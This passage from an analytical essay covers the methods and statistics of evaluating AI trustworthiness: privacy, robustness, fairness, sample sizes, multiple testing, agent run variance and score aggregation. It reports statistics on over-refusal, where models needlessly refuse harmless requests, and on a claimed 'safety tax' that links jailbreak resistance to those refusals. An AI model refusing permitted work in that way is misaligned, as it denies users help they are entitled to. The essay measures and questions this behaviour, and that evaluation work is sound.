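On all four datasets, stolen copies agreed with the original model less often when it had weak adversarial training than when it had ordinary training. With strong adversarial training, agreement was clearly higher than with ordinary training on two of the datasets. The comparison is rough because the ordinary models in the two experiments were not equally accurate, but it gives little support to the general claim that adversarial training helps thieves. The 99.7% agreement on faces may not be a success for the thief, because the original model's accuracy had fallen to 66% and the copy reproduced its mistakes too.

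Amulet cannot yet train one model with several defences at once, such as adversarial training and private training. The hospital would probably want both, and adding up the side effects of each defence used alone would not reliably predict the effects of using them together.

### Compression

A developer can also cause an interaction without trying to improve any of the six properties. Many language models are too large to run cheaply, so developers compress them and then check that they are still accurate.

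*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) studies low-rank factorization, which replaces a large table of weights with two smaller ones whose product approximates it. A table with n rows and m columns has nm numbers, while the two smaller tables, n × r and r × m, have r(n + m) in total. With n = m = 5,000 and r = 1,000, this reduces 25 million numbers to 10 million.

Asante and colleagues compressed a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 to half its size by three methods and compared each result with the original. Compression had mixed effects on privacy. The compressed models were less likely to complete email addresses that the original might have memorised from its training data. But when the researchers mentioned personal details in a conversation and later asked for them, the compressed models revealed them more often, except when the prompt included examples of a model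 disclosing such details. In that case, they leaked slightly less than the original. The researchers suggest that compression had damaged both the model's tendency to refuse and its ability to follow examples.

A tool with a single privacy score could average these effects and report no change. For a hospital assistant that handles patients' notes, the leak within a conversation may be the more serious problem.

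Compression also lowered scores on moral judgement, and two of the three methods made the model less fair. Robustness mostly improved, but that finding depends on measuring robustness as the drop in accuracy from normal to altered inputs. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% drops 30 points. If its compressed version falls from 80% to 58%, it drops only 22 points and counts as more robust, even though it gets more of the altered inputs wrong.

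Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, tested other kinds of compression. Quantization (storing weights with fewer digits) changed none of the four scores of a Qwen model with seven billion parameters by more than about 2.5 points. Pruning could do much more. One strict form of it had these effects on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Property | Original | Pruned |
| --- | --- | --- |
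| Ethics | 81.3% | 59.6% |
| Privacy | 49.2% | 42.2% |
| Robustness | 71.6% | 47.3% |
| Fairness | 36.0% | 72.0% |

Removing weights doubled the model's fairness score but made everything else worse. I doubt it made the model fairer. Part of the score depends on whether the model favours one side in subjective choices, and a badly damaged model may have stopped expressing consistent preferences. Someone using only a fairness tool would still see a large improvement.

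### Correlations across 121 language models

The largest study of correlations is *aiXamine*, published in August 2026. It has 46 tests grouped into nine services, which include hallucination and jailbreak robustness (resistance to prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training). Each of the 121 models gets a score from 0 to 100 for each service. The researchers used the same settings for every model and had only black-box access.

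The over-refusal service measures whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. A higher score means fewer needless refusals. Across the models, this score had a correlation of −0.39 with jailbreak robustness, so models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. The paper calls this a "safety tax" and concludes that it forces providers to choose between protection and usefulness.

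The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit to the other score explains. Here it is 0.39² ≈ 0.15, so about 85% of the variation in jailbreak robustness has no linear connection with over-refusal. The 95% confidence interval for r runs from −0.54 to −0.20, which corresponds to a share of 4% to 29%.

Even that interval may be too narrow if the calculation treated each model as independent evidence, because many of the models belong to the same family. Five versions of Qwen3.5, for example, all score between 98 and 100 on jailbreak robustness and between 78 and 80 on over-refusal, probably because they share one set of training decisions.

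A correlation of this size also leaves room for exceptions, and successive models from two developers illustrate this:

| Model | Jailbreak robustness | Over-refusal score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.2 | 87.9 |

OpenAI's newer model resisted jailbreaks much better but refused more harmless requests, which is consistent with a safety tax. Anthropic's newer model resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. Developers may often have to trade one property for the other, but Anthropic's older model evidently had room to improve on both. The researchers left the providers' content filters on, so some refusals may come from a filter rather than the model's training.

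Privacy correlated weakly with most other properties. The average size of its eight correlations was 0.13, and six were not statistically significant. The paper concludes that privacy is nearly independent of the other properties and that standard safety training doesn't address it. But the correlation between privacy and safety alignment (whether a model refuses harmful requests) was 0.38. The paper treats a correlation of almost the same strength, −0.39, as evidence of a systematic safety tax, so 0.38 should also count as evidence of a link. The other seven correlations average only about 0.09 in size, so the case for independence is much stronger for those properties.

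### Privacy from one generation to the next

The researchers also compared older and newer models in seven families and concluded that advances in capability often come with a loss of privacy. The best-known example is the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5, in which the overall score rose by 3.8 points and the privacy score fell by 21.7. The overall score is an average of the nine services, so it measures trustworthiness more than capability. The families also differ in how comparable the two models are:

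| Older and newer model | Overall | Privacy | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini | +3.8 | −21.7 | Full-size, then small |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 4 17B-16E | +1.2 | −13.5 | Small, then much larger |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B | +3.3 | −6.8 | Same |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 27B | −2.8 | −4.1 | Same |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 | +4.9 | −2.1 | Same product line |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.8 | −0.2 | Same product line |
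| Grok 3 mini, Grok 4 Fast | +2.6 | +1.0 | Different product lines |

The model labelled GPT-5 in the paper is the smaller GPT-5 mini, according to an appendix. The two largest drops in privacy come from pairs of models that differ in size. Among the pairs with the same published size, only Qwen had both a higher overall score and a clear loss of privacy.

Almost all of GPT-5 mini's drop also comes from one test. The privacy score is the average of four tests, one of which prompts the model for email addresses from the Enron collection, a large public set of real company emails. GPT-4o scored 96 on this test and GPT-5 mini scored 10, a difference that lowers GPT-5 mini's average by 21.6 points. The other three tests cover requests for personal information, judgements about when sharing is appropriate, and names, dates and places in court cases. The two models are about equal on these tests,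 which together account for only about 0.2 points of the drop.

The Enron result still matters, because a model that recites old company emails may recite other things. But a high score could mean either that the model has not memorised the addresses or that it declines to give them. The score also depends on the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 91.5 with no examples in the prompt and 2 with five. GPT-5 mini's privacy score doesn't show that it handles patients' details worse than GPT-4o does.

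These comparisons also do not isolate a cause, because a developer may change the data, size, training method and filters between generations. The comparisons do give a buyer a reason not to assume that a new model protects privacy as well as its predecessor did.

### A collapse in robustness

The strongest evidence of a causal interaction in *aiXamine* comes from distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.9 on adversarial robustness, while a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model known for step-by-step reasoning, scored 2.6. Privacy fell only from 78.6 to 73.5, and the over-refusal score hardly changed, so a tester who measured only those two properties would have missed the drop in robustness.

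The researchers suggest that the distilled model became overconfident because it learned only from text that DeepSeek-R1 had written and never received corrections on its own text. A small change to an input could then flip its answer. In support, they found that the distilled model's internal representations of 50 test sentences had almost nothing in common with the original model's. A different distillation method, which corrects the model on its own outputs, preserved much more of the original representations and reduced robustness only moderately.

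A simpler explanation may be that the distilled model often failed to give a usable label. The robustness tests ask the model to choose between two or three labels, so guessing would score between about 33 and 50, far above the model's 2.6. The same model scored 10 on a separate test of labeling the sentiment of sentences rewritten in other styles, where the original model had scored 79.4. Models that reason at length might run out of space before answering, since the researchers capped most answers at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Testing the model on the unaltered sentences would show whether the alterations were to blame.

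Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-14B had a robustness score of 7.9 after distillation, but a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.6, higher than the original Llama model. When Lin and colleagues distilled a Qwen model with three billion parameters from one with seven billion, the smaller model's scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness each rose by about 1 to 2.5 points.

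Whichever explanation is right, a developer who distilled Llama-3.1-8B in this way and relied on the old robustness report would be badly wrong about the new model's robustness. A change made for one purpose can therefore raise or lower another property, as premise (4) states. The evidence doesn't support fixed rules such as "more robustness means less privacy", because the size and even the direction of an effect can depend on the data, the model and the strength of the change.

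### Testing independent properties separately

A sceptic could still object that properties that don't interact can safely be tested separately. If privacy has almost no correlation with hallucination, studying them together seems wasteful. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view, arguing that the properties should be tested independently.

Establishing that two properties are independent requires testing both on the same models. *aiXamine* could report weak correlations for privacy only because its researchers ran every service on the same set of models. A weak correlation also doesn't rule out a causal interaction. If one vendor's retraining raises privacy and another's lowers it, the effects can cancel out across the market, even though each vendor's customers get a different product from the one they tested.

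However, joint testing isn't always necessary, because sometimes how a system works is enough to show that a change affecting one property won't affect another. If the hospital raises its cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7, the classifier's weights stay the same, so what it has memorised about patients doesn't change. The hospital would have to measure sensitivity again, separately for older and younger patients, but a privacy test based on the raw scores would give the same result. After retraining, the hospital would have to repeat the privacy test too, because retraining can change every weight.

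Interactions don't by themselves require a single tool either, as long as testers rerun their separate tools whenever the vendor retrains the classifier. If privacy is worse after adversarial training, the vendor can find out whether that training was the cause only by training another version without it, keeping everything else the same.

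## Sample sizes, repeated tests and cost

If the vendor retrains the classifier, the hospital needs more scans, labels and money to rerun its tests. The amount depends on how precise each result has to be and how many results the hospital wants.

### Samples for one rate and for 120

A rate measured on a sample differs by chance from the true rate. With n independent cases and a true rate p, about 95% of estimates fall within a margin

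E = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

of the truth, so a chosen margin requires n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/E² cases. The uncertainty is greatest when p is near 50%. A margin of 5 percentage points then takes 0.9604/0.0025 ≈ 384.2, which rounds up to 385 cases. Near 90%, 139 cases are enough. Halving the margin always takes four times as many.

If the hospital wants a separate rate for each of six patient groups, under four conditions, for five properties, it has 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 cells to fill. At 385 cases per cell, that is 46,200 cases. The 16-test plan for pairs of conditions was smaller because it did not estimate any rates. Cases used to measure sensitivity must also be urgent scans. If 5% of scans are urgent, the hospital has to search through about 7,700 scans to fill one of those cells.

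Sharing scans between tests reduces the total. If one scan can serve all five properties, the hospital needs 24 × 385 = 9,240 scans. If a program can create the four conditions by altering scans, for example by blurring them, 2,310 originals are enough. Joint testing therefore reduces the work for radiologists, who have to label every original. But a membership test needs scans from the training data, and if the four conditions are four X-ray machines, each machine needs its own scans.

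A limited budget usually leaves too few examples from small groups to measure their results precisely. In the hospital's fairness report, sensitivity was 92% for patients under 80 and 89% for older ones. If the 2,000 archived scans included 405 urgent scans from the younger group and 45 from the older group, and the classifier caught 373 and 40 of them, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 89% to 94% for younger patients and 77% to 95% for older ones. The hospital couldn't tell whether the classifier works equally well for older patients or much worse. Even with 385 urgent scans in each group, the difference between two rates near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

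The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 2,000 scans come from 500 patients with four scans each, and results on scans of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5. The 2,000 scans give only as much precision as 800 independent ones. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to correct for this in language model tests, where several questions may be about the same passage. Many testers apparently don't make this correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. At that rate, a reported margin of 5 points should be about 8 to 12.5 points.

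Comparing two versions of a model takes fewer cases if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose versions 3 and 3.1 of the classifier are each right on about 90% of scans, and exactly one of them is right on 6%. With n scans per version, the variance of the measured difference is about 0.06/n if the versions share scans, compared with 2 × 0.09/n = 0.18/n if they get separate sets. Sharing scans therefore gives the same precision with a third as many scans per version.

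### When no test fails

The hospital may see no rare and serious failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

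A language model that refuses all 100 harmful requests in SimpleSafetyTests could still comply with up to about 3% of similar requests. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random.

An imperfect judge weakens the bound further. If the judge is another model that detects only 70% of failures, n trials with no detected failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(0.7n), or about 4.3/n. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions a method by Feng and colleagues for certifying a failure rate with such a judge.

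### Two kinds of multiple-testing error

Suppose a hospital runs 20 independent tests on a sound model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. If the hospital treats any alarm as proof of a fault, it will usually reject a sound model.

Suppose certification requires a model to pass 20 tests, and a good model passes each with probability 0.9. If the tests' errors are independent, it passes all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. Tests that share scans tend to make errors together, which usually raises this probability, but many good models would still fail.

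Both calculations describe a good model that fails, but the burden of proof differs. In the first, the hospital presumes that the model is sound unless a test gives evidence of a fault, so a small sample favours the vendor. In the second, the vendor has to provide evidence that each property is good enough, so a small sample makes passing harder. With only 45 urgent scans from older patients, the same classifier could pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

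The usual corrections address the first case. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) defines the family-wise error rate as the probability of any false positive across all comparisons. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below 5% by requiring each of the 20 tests to raise an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The p-value is the chance of a result at least that bad from a sound model. The correction works even if the tests are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances.

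Holm's method gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many faults. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and flags each result until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a looser guarantee, limiting the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, and flags the k results with the smallest p-values.

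Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.04. Bonferroni and Holm flag only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four, because 0.009 is below 4 × 0.05/20 = 0.01, while 0.04 is above 5 × 0.05/20 = 0.0125.

Strict corrections for repeated tests make faults easier to miss. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a certain fault at the 5% level has only about a 41% chance at the 0.25% level. Restoring the original chance requires more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons between models multiplies the necessary sample by about 2.11. In its data, no gap of two points or less between models was large enough to resolve, and six of ten gaps between two and five points remained unresolved after the correction.

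Certification, which requires a model to pass all 20 tests, doesn't need a correction for repeated tests. Suppose a model with an unacceptable property has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that property. It can't pass all 20 tests without passing that one, so its chance of being certified is also at most 5%. A stricter threshold would reject more good models, so the hospital should use larger samples instead.

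For example, suppose the classifier's true sensitivity is 94% in each of 20 patient groups, and each test requires convincing evidence that it exceeds 90%. With about 400 urgent scans per group, the classifier has a 90% chance of passing each test but only a 12% chance of passing all 20. With about 760 per group, which is less than twice as many, it has a 99.5% chance of passing each test and a 90% chance of passing them all.

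| Question | Error to limit | Suitable method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does any of the 20 tests give proof of a fault? | Any false alarm | Holm |
| Which of the 120 cells need a closer look? | Too many false alarms among the flagged cells | Benjamini–Hochberg, then a retest on new scans |
| Is every required property good enough? | Approval of a model with a bad property | No correction, but larger samples |
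| Which of several models is better? | Any false difference between two models | Holm, over every pair compared |

The retest in the second row adds little testing because it covers only the flagged cells. If the classifier had no faults in any of the 120 cells, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would flag about six of them, and retesting those at the same level on new scans would leave an average of 0.3 flagged. But the retest would not detect faults that the first round missed.

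The number of pairs in the last row grows quickly because comparing K models requires K(K − 1)/2 tests (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026). *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, ranks nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

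### Answers that change between runs

The X-ray classifier should give nearly the same score each time it receives the same scan. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one right answer to a question is weaker evidence that the model will answer it correctly again.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on single tries, but they averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. The gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary easy questions, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries.

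Repeated tests matter even more for agents, language models that work through a task in steps using tools such as a browser. A small difference early in a run can lead to a different solution. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, with ten runs per problem for each configuration. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, was set to zero.

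One agent solved 34.4% of problems on a single try. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% on all five. If every problem had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% at least once and 0.5% on all five. It must therefore have solved some problems almost every time and others almost never, with an unpredictable group in between.

A stable average score can hide scenarios whose results change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding test five times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

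*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Three successes in five attempts give 0.04. Five successes and five failures both give 1, so consistency has to be reported alongside accuracy. Across 15 models, consistency was low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Overall reliability also improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases.

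Repeating runs is necessary to measure consistency, but it is an inefficient way to make an average more precise. The agent with 34.4% success had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on the same 500 problems. By the formula above, the standard error for a new set of 500 problems is about 2.1 points. Roughly half of the variance (1.5² out of 2.1²) therefore comes from chance within runs, and the rest from the choice of problems. Running the 500 problems ten times would reduce the 95% margin from about 4.2 points to 3.1. Using the same 5,000 attempts on 5,000 different problems would reduce it to about 1.3.

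### The cost of agent runs

Running the hospital's classifier on another thousand scans costs little, and most of the expense comes from labeling them. If three radiologists each spend two minutes on every scan, labeling 9,240 scans takes 924 hours of their combined time. With agents, the runs themselves are expensive.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, using nine models and nine benchmarks, or an average of $1.84 per run. At that price, 46,200 runs would cost about $85,000. They did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they estimated that doing so would cost about $20,000.

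Prices vary so much that the average is a poor guide to what any one test will cost. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median of $140 and a maximum of $2,829 for a single run of GAIA, a benchmark of 165 research and assistance tasks. Costs vary partly because of the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. On the web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Model prices also change quickly, so these figures from 2025 and early 2026 will become outdated.

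Repeating tests multiplies their cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running each task in a leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

More tasks are not always the best use of that money. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from a later version of the same leaderboard. They estimated how reliably its results rank models on a scale from 0 to 1. For one benchmark with n tasks and a scaffolds, the reliability is

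V_model / (V_model + V_task/n + V_scaffold/a + V_rest/(na)).

V_model is the variance from lasting differences between models. V_task and V_scaffold measure how much models' relative performance depends on the task and the scaffold, and V_rest is the remaining variation. As n grows, the terms containing n shrink toward zero, but V_scaffold/a stays the same. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. On the web-browsing benchmark, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

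Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues calculate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These results apply to ranking models across many kinds of tasks. A hospital that has already chosen a model and a scaffold has less use for a ranking, and the same study found scores much less reliable than rankings.

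### Testing on fewer cases

Testers can also save money by running only part of a benchmark, which works well for static benchmarks, in which the model only answers questions. Hugging Face describes a study by Perlitz and colleagues that reduced the computing needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. tinyBenchmarks replaced the 14,000 questions of MMLU with 100, with an error of about 2%. Small subsets work because most questions add little to a comparison of models once a tester has seen the answers to a well-chosen few.

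Agent benchmarks can be shortened much less, because they often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks to begin with and a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves. Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved, because the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This value is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.0475 at 95%. Across seven benchmarks, the method removed 44% to 70% of tasks, which cuts the cost of testing by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. It was unsuitable for an eighth benchmark, which had only four tasks in that range.

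When Ndzomga tested agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection methods still ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, but predictions of the full scores explained only 65% of their variance. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability. Deployment thresholds require such claims. A hospital needs to know whether a model's sensitivity exceeds 90%, and even the top-ranked model can fall below that.

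The method also discards the tasks that agents almost always solve. If a new version fails one of these, the reduced test will miss it. For a hospital assistant, such a task might be attaching a report to the right patient, which no version should get wrong.

Random subsampling has a different weakness, which is that a small sample may contain few or no examples of rare cases. If 2% of 14,000 cases concern a small patient group, the full set contains 280 such cases, but a random sample of 100 contains two on average. A failure that affects 1% of all cases would appear about 140 times in the full set, and a random sample of 100 would miss it 37% of the time.

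The hospital can make sure it tests enough scans from small groups by choosing the number from each group in advance. If one urgent scan in ten comes from a patient aged 80 or over, 770 random urgent scans include only about 77 from that group. Selecting 385 scans from patients under 80 and 385 from older patients requires the same number of labels and reduces the margin of error for the older group by more than half. This doesn't help with a rare failure that could occur in any group, because nobody knows in advance which scans to select.

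## Combining many results into one verdict

After testing, the hospital has a score for each property but only one decision to make. Any way of getting from the scores to the decision, even a manager's glance down the page, settles how much of one property is worth giving up for another. Different rules can pick different products from the same scores, as in this invented comparison of three classifiers (higher is better):

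| Classifier | Accuracy | Robustness | Privacy | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 88 | 90 | 62 | 80.0 |
| Q | 92 | 50 | 70 | 70.7 |
| R | 90 | 66 | 66 | 74.0 |

P has the highest average. If the hospital counts the properties each classifier wins, Q comes first, because it scores highest on accuracy and privacy. If the hospital requires at least 65 on every property, only R passes. A fourth rule discards only classifiers that lose to the same rival on every property, and it keeps all three.

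### What each rule assumes

A weighted average multiplies each score sᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights sum to 1.

This assumes that a gain on one property can make up for any loss on another at a fixed rate, with one point of property i offsetting wᵢ/wⱼ points of property j. With equal weights, P's 24-point lead over R in robustness outweighs being four points behind on privacy and two on accuracy. The rate is also the same at every level, so a fall in privacy from 40 to 30 lowers the combined score by the same amount as a fall from 90 to 80.

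The scores also have to be on a common scale, which is hard to achieve. In *aiXamine*, a study of 121 language models, most scores are the percentage of acceptable answers. But one privacy test measures the correlation between the model's judgements and people's, which runs from −1 to 1, and *aiXamine* rescales it to run from 0 to 100. A model whose judgements have no correlation with people's therefore gets 50 out of 100.

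Equal weights don't give properties equal influence either. Among the study's 20 highest-scoring models, jailbreak robustness ranges from 47.4 to 99.5, while robustness to unfamiliar styles of text ranges only from 82.4 to 91.6. Each counts for a ninth of the total, so jailbreak robustness can separate two of these models by up to 5.8 points and robustness to unfamiliar styles by up to 1.0. How researchers divide up the list also matters. Three of the nine properties are kinds of robustness and one is privacy, so equal weights give robustness a third of the total and privacy a ninth.

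Ranking by wins avoids the problem of scales because it uses only the order on each property. But it also ignores the size of every gap, so Q's 40-point deficit to P on robustness counts against it no more than a one-point deficit would.

Wins can also form a circle, leaving no overall winner. By *aiXamine*'s scores, GPT-5 mini beats Gemini 3 Flash on five of the nine properties, Gemini 3 Flash beats gpt-oss-120b on five, and gpt-oss-120b beats GPT-5 mini on five. Elo, a rating system from chess that some leaderboards use, always produces a ranking because it fits one number to each model's wins and losses. Each of these models has nine wins and nine losses against the other two, so Elo would rate them equal and hide the circle.

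With a minimum threshold, a high score on one property cannot make up for a score below the minimum on another, and exceeding the minimum earns no extra credit. Thresholds can also apply to single tasks. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a benchmark in which agents do office work in simulated business software. An agent gets credit for the share of a task's objectives it completes, but scores zero if it breaks any of the task's rules.

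The choice between partial credit and a strict minimum changes the result considerably. Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 68.5% on this benchmark with partial credit, but the model completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of tasks. The closest rivals the firm lists also change, from Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 on the partial-credit score to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on tasks completed in full.

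The fourth rule keeps the Pareto front, which excludes a model only if another is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. This rule assumes nothing about how to trade one property for another, so it has no weights to dispute, but it rarely rules out many models. Of *aiXamine*'s top 20 models, 19 are on the front. The exception is Qwen3.5-4B, which loses to two larger Qwen models on all nine properties. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B stays on the front only because it beats a larger model in the same family by 0.1 points on one property.

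This is roughly what to expect with so many properties. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a model would beat a given rival on all nine only once in 512 times. With two properties, the front can be short enough to be useful. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) plots overall score against cost per task, and only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are on the front, so a buyer who cares only about those two properties can ignore every other developer.

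A model that is off the front can never have the highest weighted average, as long as every weight is above zero. But some models on the front can never have it either, and R is one of them. A blend of 45% of P's scores and 55% of Q's would be 90.2, 68 and 66.4, which is better than R on all three properties. So at least one of P and Q has a higher average than R, whatever the weights. A hospital that chose by weighted average would therefore never buy R, the only classifier that meets its minimums.

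### A new competitor that reverses an order

AI-Compass, the five-module testing tool, scores models relative to each other. Zhu and colleagues give the best model on each axis 5 points and scale the others in proportion. They plot the scores on a radar chart without adding them up, but a reader who wants one verdict may well add them.

Suppose such a reader compares classifier A, with an accuracy of 0.80 and a robustness of 0.20, and classifier B, with 0.70 and 0.30. Then classifier C enters the comparison with 0.60 and 0.90. These are the points:

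| | Accuracy points | Robustness points | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, before C enters | 5.00 | 3.33 | 8.33 |
| B, before C enters | 4.38 | 5.00 | 9.38 |
| A, after C enters | 5.00 | 1.11 | 6.11 |
| B, after C enters | 4.38 | 1.67 | 6.04 |
| C | 3.75 | 5.00 | 8.75 |

Adding C to the comparison moves A from behind B to ahead of it, though neither classifier has changed. C's robustness score is three times the previous best, so each point of robustness now counts for a third as much. B's lead in robustness shrinks from 1.67 points to 0.56, which is less than A's unchanged lead of 0.63 in accuracy.

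Even if the hospital had already ruled out C for its low accuracy, C would still change the order of the other two. A vendor could exploit this by entering an extra product that it doesn't intend anyone to buy.

Fixing the scale in advance prevents the reversal. If both properties keep their original scale from 0 to 1, A and B each total 1.00 with or without C, so both verdicts came from the relative scoring. Artificial Analysis takes this precaution with an Elo rating that feeds into its overall index. It freezes each model's rating when it adds the model and converts the rating with a fixed formula, (Elo − 500)/2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The firm may still change the formula as models improve.

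AI-Compass also does not explain how "in proportion" works for the attack success rate, where lower is better. The white-box attacks succeeded 92.8% of the time against ResNet-50 and 91.4% against VGG-16. If the score is the ratio of these success rates, ResNet-50 gets 4.9 points and nearly ties with VGG-16. If it is the ratio of the attacks' failure rates, 7.2% and 8.6%, ResNet-50 gets 4.2 points and clearly loses.

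Comparing the areas of the shapes on the radar chart isn't a safe substitute for adding up points, because the person who orders the axes can make one model look much bigger. With five axes, the area is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring scores. For a model with scores of 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1, that sum is 37 if the two high scores are next to each other and 21 if they are not.

### Six sets of weights for the same models

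*aiXamine*'s scores are on a fixed scale, so a new model can't reverse the order of two others. The order still depends on the weights. With nine equal weights, GPT-5 mini leads GPT-4o by 81.8 to 78.0. GPT-4o is ahead by 21.7 points on privacy and behind by an average of 7.04 on the other eight properties. If privacy gets weight w and the others share the rest equally, GPT-4o leads when

21.7w > 7.04(1 − w),

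which means when w is above about 24.5%. A hospital that handles patients' notes could reasonably give privacy a quarter of the weight.

That calculation also depends on how the tests within the privacy score are weighted, because almost all of GPT-4o's privacy lead comes from the Enron email test. Without that test, the two models would be so close on privacy that GPT-4o would need a privacy weight of about 96% to lead overall. A buyer who adjusts only the nine weights still accepts the researchers' decision to weight the four privacy tests equally, which is the more important choice.

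The researchers examined the effect of weights more systematically by writing six profiles, one with equal weights and five for particular uses. The healthcare profile, for example, puts more weight on hallucination, privacy and safety. They then ranked the 15 best models under each profile. These are the ranks of five of them:

| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Content moderator | Research |
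| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 15 |

Four models rank first in at least one profile. GPT-4o ranks first for research but 14th as a code assistant, and the average gap between a model's best and worst rank is 6.2 places. On average, two profiles order 27% of model pairs differently, or about 29 of the 105 pairs.

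The researchers chose these weights themselves and describe them as one reasonable reading of official guidelines. To check whether the result depended on this choice, they drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, treating every possible split as equally likely. Eight models came first at least once, but one of the top four under equal weights (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5) came first in 82% of the draws.

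That is more stable than it may sound, because random splits are lopsided. On average, the property with the most weight gets about 31% of the total, nearly three times its equal share. Across all the models, a random ranking disagreed with the equal-weight ranking on about 11% of pairs. The 11% isn't directly comparable to the 27%, because it includes many pairs in which one model is far better than the other. The result suggests that changing the weights seldom makes a weak model rank as a strong one. Among the strongest models, where a buyer is most likely to want help, the order depends much more on the weights.

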